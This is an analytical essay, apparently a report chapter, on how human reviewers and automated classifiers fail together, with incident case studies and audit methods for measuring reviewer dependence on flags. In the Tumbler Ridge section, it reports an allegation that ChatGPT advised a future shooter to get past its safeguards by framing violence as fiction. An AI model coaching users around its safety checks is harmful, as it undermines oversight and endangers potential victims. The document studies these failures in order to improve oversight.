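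Later, the county discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

When a call was labelled mandatory, staff sent it for investigation 66% of the time. When the label was a mistake, they still did so 57% of the time and overrode it in the other 43% of cases, even though each override needed a supervisor.

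Staff would have investigated many of these calls anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of error caused by the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls overall. If they would have investigated the wrongly labelled calls at the same rate without the tool, Yang and Park's formula would give a degree of dependence of about 22%. These calls were probably riskier than average, which would lower the estimate, perhaps to near zero. Most groups in the radiology experiments had a much higher degree of dependence.

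The staff did even better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They also seem to have chosen well, since investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. When the score was too high, staff were noticeably more sceptical only at the very top of the scale.

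Staff investigated 58% of the calls that the tool would have labelled mandatory before it arrived and 71% of such calls afterwards, so they weren't ignoring it. But among these high-risk calls, they investigated those with a score that was far too low about as often as those with a correct one. If the displayed score made so little difference, something else must have contributed to the rise. The tool's arrival may have led staff to study the records more closely, though De-Arteaga and colleagues don't test this.

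### What the hotline staff had besides the score

Staff had heard the call, which the tool did not use. The caller's account did not come from the government databases that held the family's history, so a fault in those databases did not affect it. Staff could also open the records themselves and see the correct history. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and they had the authority to disagree with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started after 2016 would do as well.

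The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, someone might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault. Staff might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered most. The fault was also unusually easy to resist because the right answer was available in another window, which is help that a moderator who sees only the text the classifier scored doesn't have.

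### Where the three settings agree and differ

Reviewers corrected wrong flags in all three settings. YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos a quarter, the Swedish radiologists declined to recall most of the women in the top risk group, and the hotline staff overrode more than two in five mistaken labels. These results are more encouraging than those from the laboratory. The field reviewers had more experience than many of the laboratory participants, and the hotline staff also had better information.

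The settings differ in how much chance people had to catch what the software missed. Every call reached a hotline worker and every mammogram reached a radiologist, whatever the score. YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos that the company removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. YouTube's reviewers had few other ways of finding harmful videos, and no comparison of this kind could reveal the videos that neither the software nor a user had reported.

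Reductions in human review also had opposite effects. MASAI, a Swedish trial, cut the reading by 44% and found more cancers. It removed the second reader from images that were unlikely to show cancer and kept the first. Instagram acted on far less self-injury content after losing reviewers. Its owner, Facebook, had lost them where the material was worst and the software most needed their decisions. To judge how a fall in the number of reviewers affects safety, one needs to know which items lost a reader and whether they still had another.

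A conversation that scores 0.66 against a threshold of 0.70 gets no reader in a moderation queue, but would have had one under the Swedish design. That design needed about 1.15 readings per woman screened, and a platform with 10 million items a day can't have a person read every item. It could use the design only for a small part of its traffic, such as the items just below the threshold.

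## Incident reports: four ways the pair failed

The Swedish trial and the hotline study covered thousands of decisions, enough to estimate how often people corrected a machine's mistakes. An incident report usually covers only one decision, but it can include details that are lost in averages, such as who received an alert, what they could see and how many minutes passed before somebody acted.

For every incident, an investigator can ask whether the item reached a reviewer, what the reviewer knew besides the flag, whether the reviewer's decision could take effect, and whether one barrier failed or both. At a school in Nashville, the classifier raised no flag. A reviewer at Google upheld a wrong flag. Reviewers for a Maryland school district cancelled a wrong flag, but armed police came anyway. In Canada, OpenAI banned a user after human review but didn't tell the police, and eight months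 later she killed eight people.

### Antioch High School: no alert to review

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert software, which scans security-camera video for guns. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa quotes Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, who says the software is supposed to send a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a person less than a second after a gun becomes visible. That person then verifies that the threat is real. Fraser says an emergency response usually begins within 20 seconds of the detection.

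That day the software sent no alert about the shooter, so nobody had anything to verify. A district spokesman said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), while Omnilert said the gun wasn't visible to its software at all. In a later statement, which accompanies WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room.

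The two explanations call for different remedies. If the gun was in view but too far away, the barrier was in place but inadequate, and the school needs better cameras or a better classifier. If no camera with the software covered that part of the cafeteria, the barrier was missing there, and the school needs the software on more cameras. The district has since added the software to more cameras and bought scanners from another company, Evolv, that check students for weapons as they walk in.

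Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn. This shows that the software was running and could recognise a gun in front of that camera, but not that it could have recognised one at the distance the district describes.

Under either explanation, the reviewers' skill made no difference. Suppose a gun appears on just one of the school's cameras, and is equally likely to appear on any of them. With the software on a quarter of the cameras, the classifier's miss rate m would be at least 75%, however accurate the software was. Someone who walks past several cameras with a gun in hand is easier to catch, but Omnilert believes this shooter hid the gun until he reached the cafeteria. An investigator could record the human check as "never invoked", like the excavation permit in the jackhammer accident.

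An alert might not have saved the victim either. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that shooters usually take out a hidden weapon just before they use it. If he is right, a response that starts 20 seconds later comes too late to prevent the first shots, so the classifier and reviewer together aren't a prevention barrier against this kind of attack. They could still mitigate it, since an alert gives police the attacker's location. They might do more against someone who carries a gun openly through the halls, as the district's spokesman says happened at another Nashville school in 2023.

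Fixing a miss can also give reviewers more work. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that an Evolv scanner in Utica, New York, failed to detect a knife used to stab a student in October 2022. The district then made the scanner more sensitive, and the rate of false alarms doubled, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

Omnilert argues that a person watching the cafeteria camera couldn't have seen the gun either. That is true if the camera pointed elsewhere, but a guard watching all the cameras might have had a better view. The school's other protections included police officers and a check-in at the front door. These are better candidates for a second barrier than the person who verifies alerts, because they don't depend on the gun detector.

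### Google: a wrong flag upheld

In February 2021, a toddler in San Francisco had a painful swelling in his genital area. A nurse asked his parents for photographs before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Two days later, Google disabled the account for harmful content, and he lost his email, contacts and phone service. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in August 2022, calling him only Mark.

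The photographs were new, so Google couldn't have found them by matching against known abuse images. Google uses a classifier to look for uncatalogued images, and a person confirms what it flags before Google reports it to the US clearing house for such cases. Here the classifier's flag was wrong, and the reviewer confirmed it.

The reviewer apparently had little to go on besides the photographs. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in them. It told the Guardian that medical experts had trained its reviewers to look for such signs, but that they weren't medical experts themselves and didn't consult one on each case. Google's reviewers didn't have the nurse's request, which was the best evidence that the pictures were innocent.

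This may not have been automation bias. A reviewer who had never seen the flag might have reached the same conclusion, because a close-up taken for a doctor can look like an abusive picture. Yang and Park use k for the chance that an unaided reviewer condemns the item. For these photographs, k could have been high and the degree of dependence low, even though both checks failed. In that case, hiding the flag wouldn't have helped, but letting the father explain the pictures before Google acted might have.

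The father later explained them on an appeal form, but Google refused to restore the account. Google told Hill that a further review had found a video, six months older, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment. Anyone searching the account already knew about the flag, so an ambiguous video may have looked like confirmation, even though more context usually helps a reviewer correct a wrong flag.

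A San Francisco police investigator, however, obtained the contents of the account with a search warrant and decided that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact the father, but Google had disabled the father's phone number and email address in response to the flag, which made the case harder to check.

Whether one barrier failed or two depends on the harm. The police were a separate barrier against a wrongful prosecution, and they succeeded because they had other information and reached their own conclusion. The first review and the appeal were the barriers against the wrongful loss of the account. The same company ran both, and both started from the same photographs, so an INERIS analyst would probably credit only one of them. Google didn't restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

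Hill also described a father in Houston who photographed his son for a paediatrician and had much the same experience. A second case makes it less likely that the first was one careless reviewer's mistake.

### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps. The county's schools also use Omnilert, and the software flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025), a joint statement with the county police, gives this timeline:

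| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

The student had no weapon. He told reporters that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

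The reviewers had correctly cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation took effect only inside the alert system. According to the full statement, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, safety officials either validate an alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". Nothing prevented those staff from acting on an alert.

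Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the Kenwood alert, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

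By 7:23, police were responding to a report from a school of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The report stemmed from a classifier's alert that three people had already rejected. Ten people in the department had received the original alert, but the officers still arrived with guns drawn.

An investigator who counts the classifier and the reviewers as two barriers against a needless police response would find that the classifier failed and the reviewers succeeded, but police still responded. Treating the review as a complete barrier explains the failure better. Someone has to notice that the alert is wrong, decide to cancel it and make sure the cancellation stops everyone who might call the police. The barrier failed at the last of these functions. Dowell's question about the tree branch in the valve wheel applies here, because the operators in his example had made the right decision but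 the valve didn't close.

The principal accidentally acted as a blind second reviewer, judging the same image without knowing what the safety officials had decided. This arrangement can catch mistakes. If the safety officials had cancelled an alert about a real gun, the principal's call might have saved lives. But it also created an OR rule, in which either the safety officials or the principal could bring the police. If a dozen people who aren't responsible for reviewing alerts receive each one, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of calling the police about a cancelled alert, then 1,000 cancelled alerts would lead to about 12 needless calls.

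The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. Reducing the number of recipients would prevent some needless calls, but it would also leave fewer people who could correct a wrongly cancelled alert. Showing the alert and its cancellation on the same screen seems the better remedy, because a principal who had seen the cancellation could still have questioned it with the safety officials.

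The inspector general also found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required contacting the police. The quick cancellation is weak evidence that the reviewers would have recognised a real gun, because someone who cancelled every alert without looking would have been right more than 99% of the time. In the earlier model, a reviewer who minimises total errors dismisses about 90% of harmful items when 1% of the queue is harmful. Safety officials surely fear missing a gun far more than that model assumes, and some guns are easy to see, but the district would have to test its reviewers with pictures of real guns to find out whether they would recognise them.

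As with Omnilert, few alerts from Evolv's scanners were for real threats during a seven-month trial at a New York hospital. According to documents cited by Gizmodo, more than 85% of alerts were false alarms, another 14% came from police officers, and about 1% came from other people carrying weapons.

It isn't clear what the classifier reacted to. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the software had responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. To reduce wrong flags, a district would need to know which explanation was right, but better training for the principal would be useful either way. School officials said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records.

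The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI, also lists a false Omnilert alert in November 2025 that led Parkville High, another Baltimore County school, to move students elsewhere. The failure resembles Google's if reviewers validated the alert, but if they cancelled it, the district repeated its own mistake within weeks.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban without a referral

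On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at their home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that within ten days OpenAI had acknowledged banning her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police.

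O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

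The item had therefore reached a reviewer, and part of the resulting decision took effect. The ban closed her account, but she opened another, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return failed to detect her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The incident contains two failures. On her first account, the classifier worked and a person reviewed what it flagged. On the second, the people who might have recognised her were in the same position as those who verify alerts at Antioch. OpenAI has not made clear whether its content classifier flagged anything on the second account. All the conversations may have scored below the threshold, or some may have passed it and gone to a reviewer who didn't know that OpenAI had banned her before. Low scores would require a lower threshold or a better classifier, while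 a reviewer who lacked the history would need a link between the accounts. O'Leary promised to improve both.

Fictional framing may have misled both the classifier and the reviewers. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. This framing could lower a classifier's score and also reassure a reviewer, who has good reason to clear a violent scene from a novel. If the report is right, sending more of her conversations to reviewers might have helped less than one would hope.

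Either the ban or a police referral might have prevented the attack, but both relied on the same flag and the same review. Under the British fuel-storage guidance, a simple analysis could not credit them as separate barriers because they shared a sensor and an operator. The review led to a ban, which affects only what happens on ChatGPT, but not to a referral, which could have brought a police officer to the house. Nobody knows whether a visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February.

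OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referral. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of the violence they plan, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. The reviewers may therefore have applied the old criteria correctly, in which case the fault was in the policy.

### What the plaintiffs allege and what OpenAI denies

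The plaintiffs suing OpenAI give a different account, in which the reviewers wanted to call the police and others stopped them. Seven cases began in April 2026 and 30 more on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigations team saw a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the global affairs team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision with the approval of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The phrase means that the plaintiff believes the allegation but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

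In its lawsuit of 21 September, British Columbia also alleged that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety team. The province based this allegation on OpenAI whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). A victim's husband alleged in a complaint amended on 8 December that the leaders had rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

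OpenAI denies much of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public-relations factors played no part. In a 6 December court filing, the company also denied that Altman was involved.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
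|---|---|---|
| Did the conversations justify telling the police? | Not under the criteria of June 2025 | Yes, and the investigators said so |
| Who decided? | Not Lehane or Altman | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why was there no referral? | No sign of credible and imminent planning | To protect the company's reputation |
| At which function did the barrier fail? | Decide: the criteria were too strict | Act: others blocked the reviewers' decision |

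The last row is an inference from each account, and neither side has put it that way. If OpenAI's account is right, the remedy is to change the criteria, which OpenAI has done. If the plaintiffs are right, new criteria won't be enough, because the same people could block the next referral. The investigators would need authority to contact the police themselves, or at least a record of every recommendation that somebody overruled.

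The two accounts may overlap more than they appear to in the table. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who made the decision and why, but he doesn't dispute that investigators recommended a referral. When O'Leary wrote that "we" had not identified credible and imminent planning, she could have meant the reviewers or the company as a whole. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police, so at least some people there must have thought the question worth discussing. Altman later apologised to the town because the company had not alerted the police, but his apology doesn't establish who recommended what.

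No court has ruled on any of these allegations. In September, OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). EconoTimes reports that a hearing on dismissal is due on 11 February 2027. The RCMP is still investigating, and British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest.

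On 3 December, a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, apart from exchanges about making weapons and explosives. The logs should help an investigator determine what the reviewers could have read in June 2025. Only OpenAI's internal records could show how much the reviewers did read, whether they saw a score, and what they recommended.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says in its December filing that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. The company also points to more than 10,000 messages that mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff, which supports its argument that she didn't reveal her target. But each time ChatGPT refused, the model had identified a request it shouldn't fulfil. An investigator would want to know how many of the refusals were on the second account, and whether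 repeated refusals could send an account to a reviewer. If they couldn't, OpenAI wasn't using a second source of warnings.

### What case reports cannot show

One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible. Kenwood, for example, shows that police may respond even after an alert is cancelled. But investigators know about these four cases because something went wrong. Suppose a classifier and its reviewers stop 95 of 100 attacks. The five failures lead to lawsuits and newspaper articles, while the 95 successes usually leave no public trace, so anyone who studies only the published cases will find that the system failed every time.

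For the same reason, no one can calculate a degree of dependence from case reports. Yang and Park's formula requires both the number of wrong flags that reviewers judged and the number they upheld. Hill reported that Google had disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and she described two fathers who had done nothing wrong. Few people will go to a newspaper after a company accuses them of such a crime, so dividing two by 270,000 would be meaningless. Two vivid cases also don't show that Google's reviewers usually uphold wrong flags.

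Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts a year that discuss gun violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Four of the five describe a shooting in unusual detail, but so do 4% of the others, most of whom are writing fiction or working through a fear. An investigator who reads only the attackers' accounts will see the sign in four of the five and may wonder how anyone overlooked it. But reviewers who reported every account with that sign would have sent the police about 404 names, about 400 of them harmless. OpenAI has said it would refer the June 2025 account to the police today, but that statement is hard to assess without knowing how many other accounts it would refer under the new criteria.

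Most of the accounts also come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Google described what its own reviewers had seen. The school district and Omnilert each explained the Antioch miss in a way that reduced their own blame, and Omnilert is a defendant in a survivor's lawsuit. Kenwood is the best documented of the four because an outside official questioned the people involved, but its timeline still came from the school system and the police.

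An incident can have many reports but few sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, the entry for Tumbler Ridge, lists 45 reports in several languages. Much of their coverage of what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 comes from the company's own statements or from the employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Articles that repeat the same sources are not independent of each other, and neither are reviewers who have all seen the same label.

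Early reports can also leave out the reviewer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, the entry for Kenwood, relies on three press reports from the first days. According to one, the AI system itself called the police. The entry's summary doesn't mention that people reviewed the alert and cancelled it, and software classified the main cause as "AI". An investigator who used the entry to study how classifiers and reviewers fail together would wrongly record that nobody had checked the false alert, when three people had reviewed it and all judged it correctly.

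## Audits that measure how far reviewers depend on the classifier

Operators can collect the counts needed to estimate dependence, which incident reports can't provide, because they have the classifier's scores, control what appears on reviewers' screens and can give the same item to a second person.

An investigator needs tests that separate the classifier's misses, the reviewers' own errors and the errors reviewers make because of the classifier's output. A plain accuracy figure can't separate these, and it can also mislead. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the share of correct predictions is a poor measure when harmful items are rare. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

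### Blind review of decided items

In a blind review, a second person judges an item without seeing the flag, the score or the first decision. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Houston's crime laboratory does this for some firearms cases. Normally, the second examiner of a bullet or cartridge case can read the first examiner's notes. For a blind verification, the laboratory masks the notes and conclusions, and a manager records both results before the examiners discuss them.

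A moderation team could do the same with flags it now knows were wrong. It would remove all classifier output, including highlighted passages, and mix the items with others in the same proportions as the live queue. In the earlier example, reviewers upheld 80 of 200 wrong flags. If blind reviewers condemned 30 of the same 200 items, Yang and Park's formula would give a degree of dependence of about 29%.

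Blind reviewers who know they are part of an audit may take more care than usual. If they do, they will make fewer errors than the live reviewers did, and the operator will wrongly attribute the difference to the flag. It is safer to mix the audit items into ordinary work. The audit also requires establishing which flags were wrong, and a sample drawn from successful appeals leaves out everyone who never appealed.

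### Random samples of unflagged items

To find what the classifier missed, someone has to look at a random sample of the items it let through, because blind review of flagged items can't reveal those misses.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's daily sampling in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. For over a year, Pinterest has used these samples to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Items with many views and high risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, but every item has some chance, and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances. At the same labelling budget, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work. The results correlate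 only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that counting reports is no substitute for sampling.

The main difficulty is that harmful items are rare among those the classifier doesn't flag. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million items are harmful and the classifier misses 100 of them, so about one unflagged item in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 10,000 unflagged items will find one harmful item on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. Finding none would rule out only a classifier miss rate above roughly 25%. To find 30 harmful items, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged ones, which would take 3,000 hours at 36 seconds each.

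Sampling by risk score reduces this work, but less reliably for the misses that matter most here, harmful items with very low scores. If the chance of selection is proportional to the score, an item that scores 0.01 is one-sixtieth as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.60, but gets 60 times the weight in the estimate if it is. Finding a single harmful item with a low score can therefore change the estimate greatly.

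Labelling errors can also distort an audit. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the apparent violations are false. If only one in 10,000 unflagged items is harmful, the same labeller would produce ten false violations for each real one. Experts can recheck every apparent violation because there are few of them, but this doesn't recover the harmful items that the labeller also missed. A language model used as the labeller would therefore make the classifier look better than it is if both miss the same kinds of harmful content.

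### Planted test items

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags.

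It took about 100 planted items per screener to tell strong screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the minimum that psychologists usually accept. By the last half-year it took 189, because nearly everyone was scoring highly. Screeners may have improved or may have come to recognise the images. If items were planted at the airport's rate, a moderator who handles 700 items a day would see 100 planted ones within a week, while a specialist who reads 40 long conversations a day would need about four months.

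Screeners with better scores on planted images also found more real prohibited items when testers carried them through the checkpoint. However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. An operator whose reviewers catch 90% of planted threats should therefore expect them to catch less than 90% of real ones.

An operator can measure r, the share of harmful flagged items that reviewers dismiss, by planting invented threats with flags. Maguire and Dunn evaluated this arrangement for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using a scanner that sounds an alarm for possible explosives and leaves screeners to pick out the harmless bags. To measure w, the share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold, an operator must also plant harmless items with flags. The European airport planted only threats, so its data don't cover false alarms.

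Planting an item before it reaches the classifier tests both the classifier and the reviewer. The Houston laboratory enters staff fingerprints in a local police database under false names, then submits matching prints as if they came from a burglary or car theft. If the examiner finds no match, a manager checks whether the right person appeared in the list of candidates from the database search. The examiner overlooked the match if the person was listed; otherwise the search failed and the examiner is not blamed. An operator could plant a threat and check in the same way whether the classifier or the reviewer missed it.

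Houston's quality staff make their test samples realistic by copying the police department's packaging, case numbers and wording. Of 973 samples they submitted across the laboratory between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Using the local database also keeps the prints out of state and federal searches. A moderation team would need a similar precaution so that nobody reports an invented attack to the police.

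Tests with planted items can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are if the reviewers avoid definite answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that one laboratory's examiners made no wrong identification or elimination in 51 planted cases. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of comparisons where the two items were known to have come from the same gun or from different guns. The laboratory accepts that answer, and some of the evidence was deliberately poor. Moderators can similarly give a case low priority, so an operator should decide in advance whether a low-priority rating counts as catching a planted threat.

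### Hiding or changing the score

An operator can hide the score from a random share of reviewers and compare their decisions with everyone else's. Randomisation makes the items in both groups similar on average, so a difference in decisions shows the score's influence. Reviewers of a flagged queue still know that the classifier flagged everything in it, unless the operator mixes in some unflagged items.

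The result of an audit can depend on whether the operator randomises cases or reviewers. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a trial in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Seeing scores for some cases may change how a judge decides the others, so the odd-numbered cases don't show what the judge would do without any scores. Assigning each reviewer to work either with or without scores avoids this problem but requires more reviewers.

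Some operators may hesitate to withhold a useful score or show a false one. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did neither. They trained two models of similar accuracy to predict admission to a selective US university, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. No applicant got a score from a model known to be worse, yet the models disagreed about 73% of applicants, typically by one or two points on a ten-point scale.

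The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 1.1 points, which would be a substantial influence because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. Like the hotline staff in Pennsylvania, the officers had far more information than the model's output, including essays and recommendation letters. No score decided whether they read an application. A platform could run the same kind of test with two versions of its classifier, using items that both versions flag.

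Fingerprint examiners work from a ranked list of possible matches, which researchers can shuffle. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which examiners spent more time on whichever print had been randomly placed at the top. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that one fingerprint service is considering hiding the score and shuffling the list in routine work. A platform could shuffle part of its review queue to test whether reviewers treat items near the top as more serious.

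Operators can also have reviewers record a judgement before the score appears, which yields a blind decision on every item. But this changes the behaviour the operator wants to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment on predicting re-arrest and finds that judging first brought people's reliance on the AI closer to the right level, but didn't necessarily help them recognise when the AI was more likely than they were to be right.

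### Items just above and just below a threshold

Operators with good logs can measure a flag's effect on reviewers without running an experiment. Items that score 0.69 and 0.71 are about equally likely to be harmful, so if the flagging threshold is 0.70 and reviewers treat the two groups very differently, the flag is the likely reason.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) applied this method to 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where coloured dots mark edits that a classifier flags as possibly damaging. On the English edition, editors undid about 5.6% of edits just below the lowest threshold and 17% of those just above it. At the middle threshold, the share rose from 25% to 47%.

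These jumps reflect both attention and automation bias, because a dot draws attention to an edit and also suggests that it is bad. The extra reversals seem to have been no less justified than the others. When editors reversed edits by unregistered users near the middle threshold, a third person restored 3.1% of those edits below the threshold and 2.8% above it. This is only a rough check, because nobody reviews most reversals.

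On Wikipedia, people can find and undo an edit that the classifier hasn't marked with a dot, but in a moderation queue nobody reads the items below the threshold. Comparing removal rates just above and below the threshold would therefore mostly show that unread items don't get removed. An operator could send reviewers a random share of the items just below the threshold to estimate how many harmful items in that range go unreviewed. That sample wouldn't include a threat that scored far below the threshold, such as 0.05.

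The thresholds on Wikipedia differed between languages and changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could make the comparison only because the Wikimedia Foundation had logged each edit's original score and the exact time of every threshold change. Rescoring old edits with a newer model would have put some of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

### TikTok's dual review

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by TikTok staff, reports that the company labels about 200,000 videos a day to train its enforcement models and measure how common violations are. For subjective rules, such as the one on sexually suggestive content, a model and a person each label the video. If they disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote. Models never get two of the three votes, because a second model usually repeats the first one's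 answer.

For simpler rules, the model labels each video first, and TikTok accepts the label without human review if the model's confidence is high enough. Quality-control staff sample these labels at the same rate as human labels. The model has cut human labelling by 27% to 85%, depending on the rule.

Under dual review, a person judges every video whatever the model concludes, so the model doesn't determine which videos people review. The simpler process sends people only the videos the model is unsure about. Checking a sample of the confident labels can show how often they are wrong, but it corrects only the errors in that sample.

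In dual review, whether the human vote is otherwise separate from the model's depends partly on whether annotators can see the model's label, which the paper doesn't say. Suppose the model mislabels 20% of violating videos and each person, working alone, mislabels 10%. If all their errors are independent, the final label is wrong for 4.6% of those videos. If people see the model's label and go along with it 40% of the time, the error rate rises to about 14.5%, although the model still has only one vote.

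Even with the label hidden, the annotators and the model apply the same guidelines, and TikTok trains some of its labelling models on human labels. Both can therefore mislabel the same video, and when they agree, the video gets no third review. Dual review with hidden labels would deserve substantial credit as a second check, but less than a fully independent review would.

However, it would check labels, not harm directly. Labels alone don't trigger removals, because separate enforcement models do that and have their own review and appeals.

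### Records an investigation should secure

These tests show how reviewers usually behave. To explain a single failure, an investigator also needs the records for the item involved, and should ask for them before the operator deletes logs or retires the model.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, score and threshold on the day | Whether the classifier flagged the item, and whether a recent change made the difference |
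| Routing log | Whether a flag, a user report or a random sample brought the item to a person, or software closed it |
| Queue length and waiting time | Whether review could have come in time |
| Seconds spent on the item | Whether the reviewer could have read it |
| What the screen showed | Whether the reviewer saw the score, the highlights, the full conversation and the user's history |
| Who could overrule the reviewer, and who did | Whether the decision could take effect |

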